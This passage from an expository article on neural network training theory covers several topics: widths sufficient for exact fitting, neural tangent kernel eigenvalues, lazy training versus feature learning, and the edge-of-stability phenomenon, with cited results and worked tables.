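That count assumes that all the terms have the same sign, and the formula for the length gives a smaller correction. Errors of size 1 have a combined length of √N, so the correction is at most √(N/(λM)). For ReLU neurons and unrelated inputs, λ is about 0.34 however many examples there are, so 100 examples with 10,000 neurons give a correction of about 0.17. With λ constant, the width needs to be some multiple of N but doesn't need to exceed N². In practice, λ falls as more examples are added to the same input space, and random fluctuations in K matter more when N is large, so the width needed depends on the data.

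Other researchers have looked for network sizes at which gradient descent provably reaches an exact fit. Song and colleagues compiled the following results, given here as numbers of parameters without constants, logarithmic factors or the effect of depth:

| Network | Layers trained | Sufficient size | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any depth, ReLU | All | N²⁴ | 10⁷² |
| Any depth, ReLU | All | N⁸ | 10²⁴ |
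| One hidden layer, ReLU | All | N⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| One hidden layer, ReLU | Hidden only | N² | 1,000,000 |
| One hidden layer, smooth activation | All | N^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Any depth, ReLU | Output only | N | 1,000 |

Song and colleagues proved the N^1.5 result themselves. The N² result for training only the hidden layer comes from *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019), which also shows that the solution is near the starting point. The drop from N²⁴ to N⁸ comes from better proofs, since both results are for deep ReLU networks. The N^1.5 result is lower partly because it covers an easier case. Song and colleagues note that proofs for deep networks, and for non-smooth activation functions, have needed many more parameters.

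These figures also leave out the smallest eigenvalue, λ, of the infinitely wide network's kernel. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) gives the full N⁶ condition as a width of at least a constant times N⁶/λ⁴, so halving λ raises the required width sixteenfold. The lectures also report that the linear approximation of a two-layer network can fit arbitrary labels under a much milder condition, namely that the width times the number of inputs exceeds N by a logarithmic factor.

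For deep networks, *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) first derived the growth of the smallest eigenvalue for layers that are all at least N⁴ wide, then relaxed the width requirement to a single layer of about N neurons. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) reduced it to about √N neurons per layer, again up to logarithmic factors. Such a network has about N parameters, which is roughly the minimum generally needed to fit N arbitrary numbers. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen much with depth.

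At this minimum width, an exact fit exists but need not be close to the start. With M near √N, the formula gives a correction about as long as the starting vector, which is too long for the linear approximation. To prove that gradient descent succeeds, Bombari and colleagues therefore started with much larger output weights, which increases J and shortens the correction. They also gave each neuron in the last hidden layer a duplicate with the opposite output weight, so that all outputs start at exactly zero. In their experiments, ordinary random starting weights were enough for four-layer ReLU networks to fit random targets, but only once the width reached order √N.

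Other proofs don't require a nearby solution. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) shows that about log N neurons can be enough if the inputs have many dimensions and are only weakly correlated. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one wide block near the output and lets the parameters move far. But it guarantees only that training comes close to a point where the gradient is zero, and the network may not fit the data exactly there.

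### Fitting points and approximating a function

A network that fits N points can output anything between them. Approximating a function everywhere is harder, and Amari treated it only in a remark. He thought a good approximation to a sufficiently smooth function should also exist near a random start, but said this needed a separate proof.

*Random Vector Functional Link Networks for Function Approximation on Manifolds* (Needell, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) studies networks with frozen random hidden weights and repairs a flawed 1995 proof by Boris Igelnik and Yoh-Han Pao. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, one can choose a distribution for the hidden weights so that, with suitable output weights, the average squared error falls below the tolerance at a rate of 1/M, where M is the number of hidden neurons. But the number of neurons that guarantees a given accuracy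 grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, this number grows exponentially only with the dimension of that surface for a modified network.

Training the hidden weights can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* cites a classic result that the error falls as 1/M with M adjustable hidden neurons but only as 1/M^(2/d) with M fixed ones, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error takes twice as many adjustable neurons but 32 times as many fixed ones. The slower rate applies when the fixed neurons are chosen in advance for a whole class of functions, whereas Needell and colleagues choose the distribution to suit the function.

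Li, Sonoda and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic. In *How Powerful are Shallow Neural Networks with Bandlimited Random Weights?*, they argue that if the hidden weights stay within a fixed range, the error cannot fall below a certain level, however many neurons the network has. They extend this to networks whose hidden weights stay close to their starting values during training, and so also within a limited range.

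*On the Approximation Lower Bound for Neural Nets with Random Weights* (Sonoda, Li and colleagues, 2020), a preprint of the same work, discusses an objection. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. Any finite ReLU network therefore has an equivalent with arbitrarily small hidden weights, so limiting their range cannot by itself prevent a good approximation. Sonoda and colleagues reply that this rescaling works only for a finite number of neurons and makes the output weights large. But every actual network is finite, so for ReLU networks the limit's real effect is to require larger output weights. The 2023 theorem assumes a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU.

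A solution can lie near the initial random network even when the total change needed in the output weights is large. Suppose that reaching a given accuracy requires changes whose absolute values sum to C. A very wide random layer contains many neurons with nearly the same hidden weights, so the changes can be spread across their output weights. If each of M output weights changes by about C/M, the correction has a length of about C/√M, which tends to 0 as the network widens. However, C can be very large for a function with fine detail in many dimensions, and M must be much larger than C² for the solution to be close.

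## Do trained networks behave as the neural tangent kernel and lazy training predict?

Very wide networks with standard random weights train much as the neural tangent kernel K predicts. Their weights reach a solution close to where they started, and K hardly changes. In narrower networks, and in wide ones with a different scaling, K can change considerably during training, and these networks often perform better. Amari's 2020 theorem is compatible with both outcomes because it establishes only that a solution exists near the starting weights.

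### Why F and K share their eigenvalues

Suppose that v is an eigenvector of K, so that JᵀJv = λv. Multiplying both sides by J/N gives

(JJᵀ/N)(Jv) = (λ/N)(Jv)

So if λ is positive, Jv is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ/N. Jv is not zero in this case, because its squared length is λ|v|². The vector v describes a pattern of errors, with one entry for each example, and Jv gives the direction in parameter space that corrects this pattern. In the three-neuron toy network, equal errors v = (1, 1) give Jv = (3, 3, 4) and opposite errors v = (1, −1) give Jv = (−1, 1, 0), which are the two sensitive directions of F.

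Karakida, Akaho and Amari posted the preprint of their eigenvalue paper in June 2018. In the published version, they call K/N the dual of F and use it as a calculating device. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler posted *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) in the same month. They proved that K approaches a fixed matrix as the hidden layers widen and stays there during training, but they did not derive how the eigenvalues depend on width and on N. Karakida and colleagues derived that dependence only for fixed random weights.

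### How K drives the outputs towards the targets

Let f be the list of outputs on the training set and y the list of targets. With the squared error averaged over the examples, the earlier rule for one gradient step becomes, for small steps,

df/dt = (η/N)K(y − f)

where t counts the steps. If K stays constant, an error pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−ηλt/N), whatever the other patterns do.

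A constant K also determines the outputs on new inputs. Let k be the list of inner products between the gradient for a new input and those for the N examples. Training to an exact fit changes the new output by kᵀK⁻¹e, where e is the list of initial errors. In the toy network, if the hidden neurons output 2, 2 and 1 for a new input, then k = (8, 8), and correcting an error of 1 on each training example raises the new output by 16/17. K thus measures how similar two inputs are for the network, and training never changes this measure if K is constant.

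K is plausibly constant because a solution lies near the initial parameters. K depends on the parameters through J, which changes little if the parameters move only slightly and the second derivatives are small.

The outputs can change while the hidden neurons hardly do, because the small changes in many neurons add up. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, work out the sizes for one hidden layer of M neurons. Each output weight vᵢ is about 1/√M, and a training step changes the activity of neuron i in proportion to vᵢ, so that change is also about 1/√M. Its effect on the output is proportional to vᵢ², which is about 1/M and never negative. The M effects therefore don't cancel, and they add up to a change of order 1.

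Jacot and colleagues tested whether the tangent kernel K stays fixed during training in four-layer ReLU networks. After 200 training steps, K had grown visibly at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. In another experiment, narrower networks seemed to learn faster, possibly because a growing K has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

### Some errors shrink slowly

Researchers studying the kernel usually write each weight as σω/√M and train ω, which starts with variance 1. The starting network is the same, but its derivatives with respect to ω are σ/√M times those with respect to the original weights. K is therefore multiplied by σ²/M, which removes its dependence on width.

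The dependence on N remains. Karakida and colleagues showed that the largest eigenvalue of K still grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the mean eigenvalue does not. For the earlier three-layer ReLU network with σ² = 2, their formulas give:

| Examples N | Largest eigenvalue of K | Each of the others | Steps to halve the slower errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 142 | 4.6 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1,376 | 4.6 | 206 |
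| 10,000 | 13,719 | 4.6 | 2,050 |

The last column assumes half the maximum learning rate, at which the error that all examples share disappears in one step. This shared error limits the learning rate, so the remaining errors shrink more slowly. The table also assumes a width far greater than N. In an actual network, the smaller eigenvalues spread out, and the smallest slow training further.

Jacot and colleagues found a similar gap for real images. For 512 MNIST digits and a network of width 10,000, the three largest eigenvalues, divided by N, were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first corresponds to shifting all outputs by nearly the same amount. At a learning rate of 1, that part of the error would halve in about 15 steps and the next part in about 640. They see this as a reason to stop training early, because the patterns learned most slowly are often noise.

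Subtracting the mean output removes the large eigenvalue of K, as it does for F.

### A test during training

Karakida and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalues during training. They trained five random networks with L = 3, M = 2,000 and two outputs by gradient descent on 100 Gaussian inputs, using labels generated by another network with the same architecture. The loss was the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

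The largest eigenvalue of F stayed constant, as the theory predicts, and the training loss followed the curve calculated from the initial K. For the cross-entropy version of F, the largest eigenvalue instead fell towards zero. This matrix is JQJᵀ/N, where Q is the factor from the softmax. With two classes, the entries of Q for one example have size g(1 − g), where g is the probability of the first class. This size is 0.25 when g = 0.5 and 0.0099 when g = 0.99. The eigenvalue can therefore fall because the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, even though J has hardly changed.

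The conditions favoured the theory, because the networks had millions of parameters for 100 examples and a network of the same kind had generated the labels.

### Laziness comes from the scale of the output

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) coined the term "lazy training" for training in which a model behaves like its linear approximation at initialization. They argue that the scale of the model's output causes this behavior, and that width matters only through its effect on that scale.

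Scaling up a model's output can make its training lazy without adding width, as a model with a single weight shows. Let its output be α(w² − 1), starting from w = 1, with a target of 1. If α = 1, w has to rise to 1.414, and the derivative of the output grows by 41 per cent. If α = 100, w only has to rise to 1.005, and the derivative grows by 0.5 per cent, so training is lazy.

For squared error, Chizat and colleagues derive a general condition. Training is lazy if

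|e| × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of J)²

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both J and the second derivatives by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α if the initial error stays the same. In a two-layer network, dividing the sum over hidden neurons by √M makes the ratio shrink as the network widens. Dividing by M instead does not, and the neurons continue to move however wide the network is.

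Chizat and colleagues then tested whether laziness is desirable. They trained two widened convolutional networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image. To make training lazy, they multiplied the output by ten million. They compared the results with two published linear methods that use fixed features:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
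|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Random features, linear | not given | 84.2 |
| Prior features, linear | not given | 82.3 |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The lazy networks fit even their own training images poorly, although a linear model with so many parameters should be able to fit them well. Chizat and colleagues attribute a similar failure in another of their experiments to the very uneven eigenvalues of the linearized model. Part of the gap therefore reflects slow training rather than the quality of the initial features. They also cite a linearized convolutional network, designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4 per cent, which is much better than 61.7 but still well below ordinary training.

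They claim that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit, though they don't deny that standard networks approach it as all their layers widen.

### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Yang and Hu showed that even an infinitely wide network need not be lazy. They considered scalings in which the initial size of each layer's weights and the learning rate vary as powers of the width. If training changes the outputs without blowing up, exactly one of two things happens: the activities in the last hidden layer change by order 1, which is called feature learning, or the outputs evolve under a kernel that stays constant during training.

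For one hidden layer, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Constant kernel | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Initial size of an output weight | 1/√M | 1/M |
| Learning rate for the hidden weights | order 1 | order M |
| Change in a hidden neuron's activity per step | 1/√M | order 1 |
| Initial output | order 1 | close to 0 |

In the second column, the smaller output weights make the gradients for the hidden weights smaller, but the higher learning rate more than compensates.

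The random networks in Amari's theory use the standard scaling. Yang and Hu found that this scaling permits only learning rates of order 1/M, where M is the width, which agrees with the limit Karakida and colleagues derived from the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. At those rates, the infinitely wide network follows a constant kernel, but this result holds only when the number of training steps does not grow with the width. A standard network of finite width can still learn features.

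The difference matters most when a network learns one task and then transfers to another. Yang and Hu trained networks on Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors, placing words used in similar contexts close together. The vectors for American cities and states remained essentially random with a constant kernel, but feature learning separated the cities from the states, more clearly in wider networks.

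They also used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, where the network sees one example of each of five characters and must then classify new examples of them. Guessing gives 20 per cent accuracy. Networks in the constant-kernel limit reached 41.68 per cent, a finite network that could learn features reached 64.54 per cent, and the infinitely wide feature-learning network did better. All of these networks used linear neurons, so the improvement came from training the hidden layer rather than from a more complicated activation function.

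### How this affects Amari's theorem

These results are consistent with the 2020 theorem, but they show that training need not reach the nearby solution that the theorem proves exists. The proof with frozen hidden weights requires only a wide layer of random neurons. Networks under Yang and Hu's feature-learning scaling also start training with such a layer, so changing each output weight by about 1/M would fit the training set. But gradient descent also changes the hidden weights and reaches a different solution.

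The theorem does not cover new inputs either. Amari adds only that random features should produce a form of double descent, in which the error on new examples rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples and then falls again. This omission matters because the lazy networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments also started from random weights, but generalized much worse than the others.

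### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For the squared error, the Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix F at an exact fit. A constant kernel K would therefore keep the sharpness near its starting value if the initial errors contribute little to the Hessian. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found instead that sharpness usually keeps rising during training until it reaches a limit set by the learning rate.

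Cohen and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of width 200 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images at every step. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent should become unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/0.01 = 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. About 215 steps later the training error jumped, but training did not diverge. The error kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. In a similar run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness started rising again until it reached the new limit of 300. With momentum μ and learning rate η, the sharpness settles at 2(1 + μ)/η, the same threshold as in the learning-rate limit of Karakida and colleagues.

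*Self-Stabilization* (2022) relates the initial rise in sharpness to the direction of the gradient, because for most of training the steps that reduce the error also increase the sharpness. A loss of ½sx², with parameters s and x, shows how the swings can reduce it. The curvature along x is s, so x swings ever more widely once s exceeds 2/η. But the derivative with respect to s is x²/2, so each step also lowers s by ηx²/2. The swings grow until they bring s back below 2/η.

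Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, found that the length of the output weight vector is a useful indicator of sharpness. This fits the structure of K, because the part from the hidden weights contains the squares of the output weights, so K tends to grow as the output weights grow. Their proof covers two-layer linear networks under additional assumptions.

When a VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. This lowered the largest stable learning rate from 0.32 to 0.0009. The random starting weights are therefore a poor guide to sharpness later in training.

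Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. This helps reconcile their results with the constant eigenvalue in the 2021 test, where the networks were ten times as wide and had one-fiftieth as many examples to fit. With cross-entropy, they saw the sharpness fall late in training as predictions became confident. But the largest eigenvalue of K kept rising in their network, so K was not constant.

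Most practical training uses small batches, where the sharpness does not settle at a particular value but still depends strongly on the learning rate and batch size.

### Where a kernel description can hold

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the conditions behind the usual theory, including infinitely wide hidden layers, special scaling factors, an infinitely small learning rate, unlimited training time and parameters that stay close to their initial values. Not all of these are necessary, since Yang and Hu obtain a constant kernel with a fixed number of ordinary-sized training steps. Width and scaling are harder to do without because they keep the parameters close to their initial values.

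Lazy training remains useful in proofs, where researchers can choose a network that suits the theorem. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) applies it to a network that learns to approximate hard-to-calculate probability distributions. The hidden weights start as random Gaussian values and the output weights start at zero. The proof then bounds how far each weight can move in a fixed training time. Its guarantee applies to a sufficiently wide network and doesn't show how large models train in practice.

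Fine-tuning trains an already trained model on a new task. Yang and Hu prove that in the constant-kernel limit, the earlier training gives no advantage over random weights, even if fine-tuning adjusts every layer. Language models such as BERT depend on their earlier training, so a kernel fixed at the random start cannot describe their learning as a whole.

The neural tangent kernel might still describe fine-tuning, with K calculated from the trained weights. The condition that Chizat and colleagues derived compares the initial error with J and the second derivatives at whatever point training begins, so it does not require a random start. A model that already nearly solves the new task has a small initial error, which makes the condition easier to meet, but researchers would have to measure whether a particular model meets it. Even if it does, the eigenvalue formulas for random networks may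 not apply, because J comes from trained weights.
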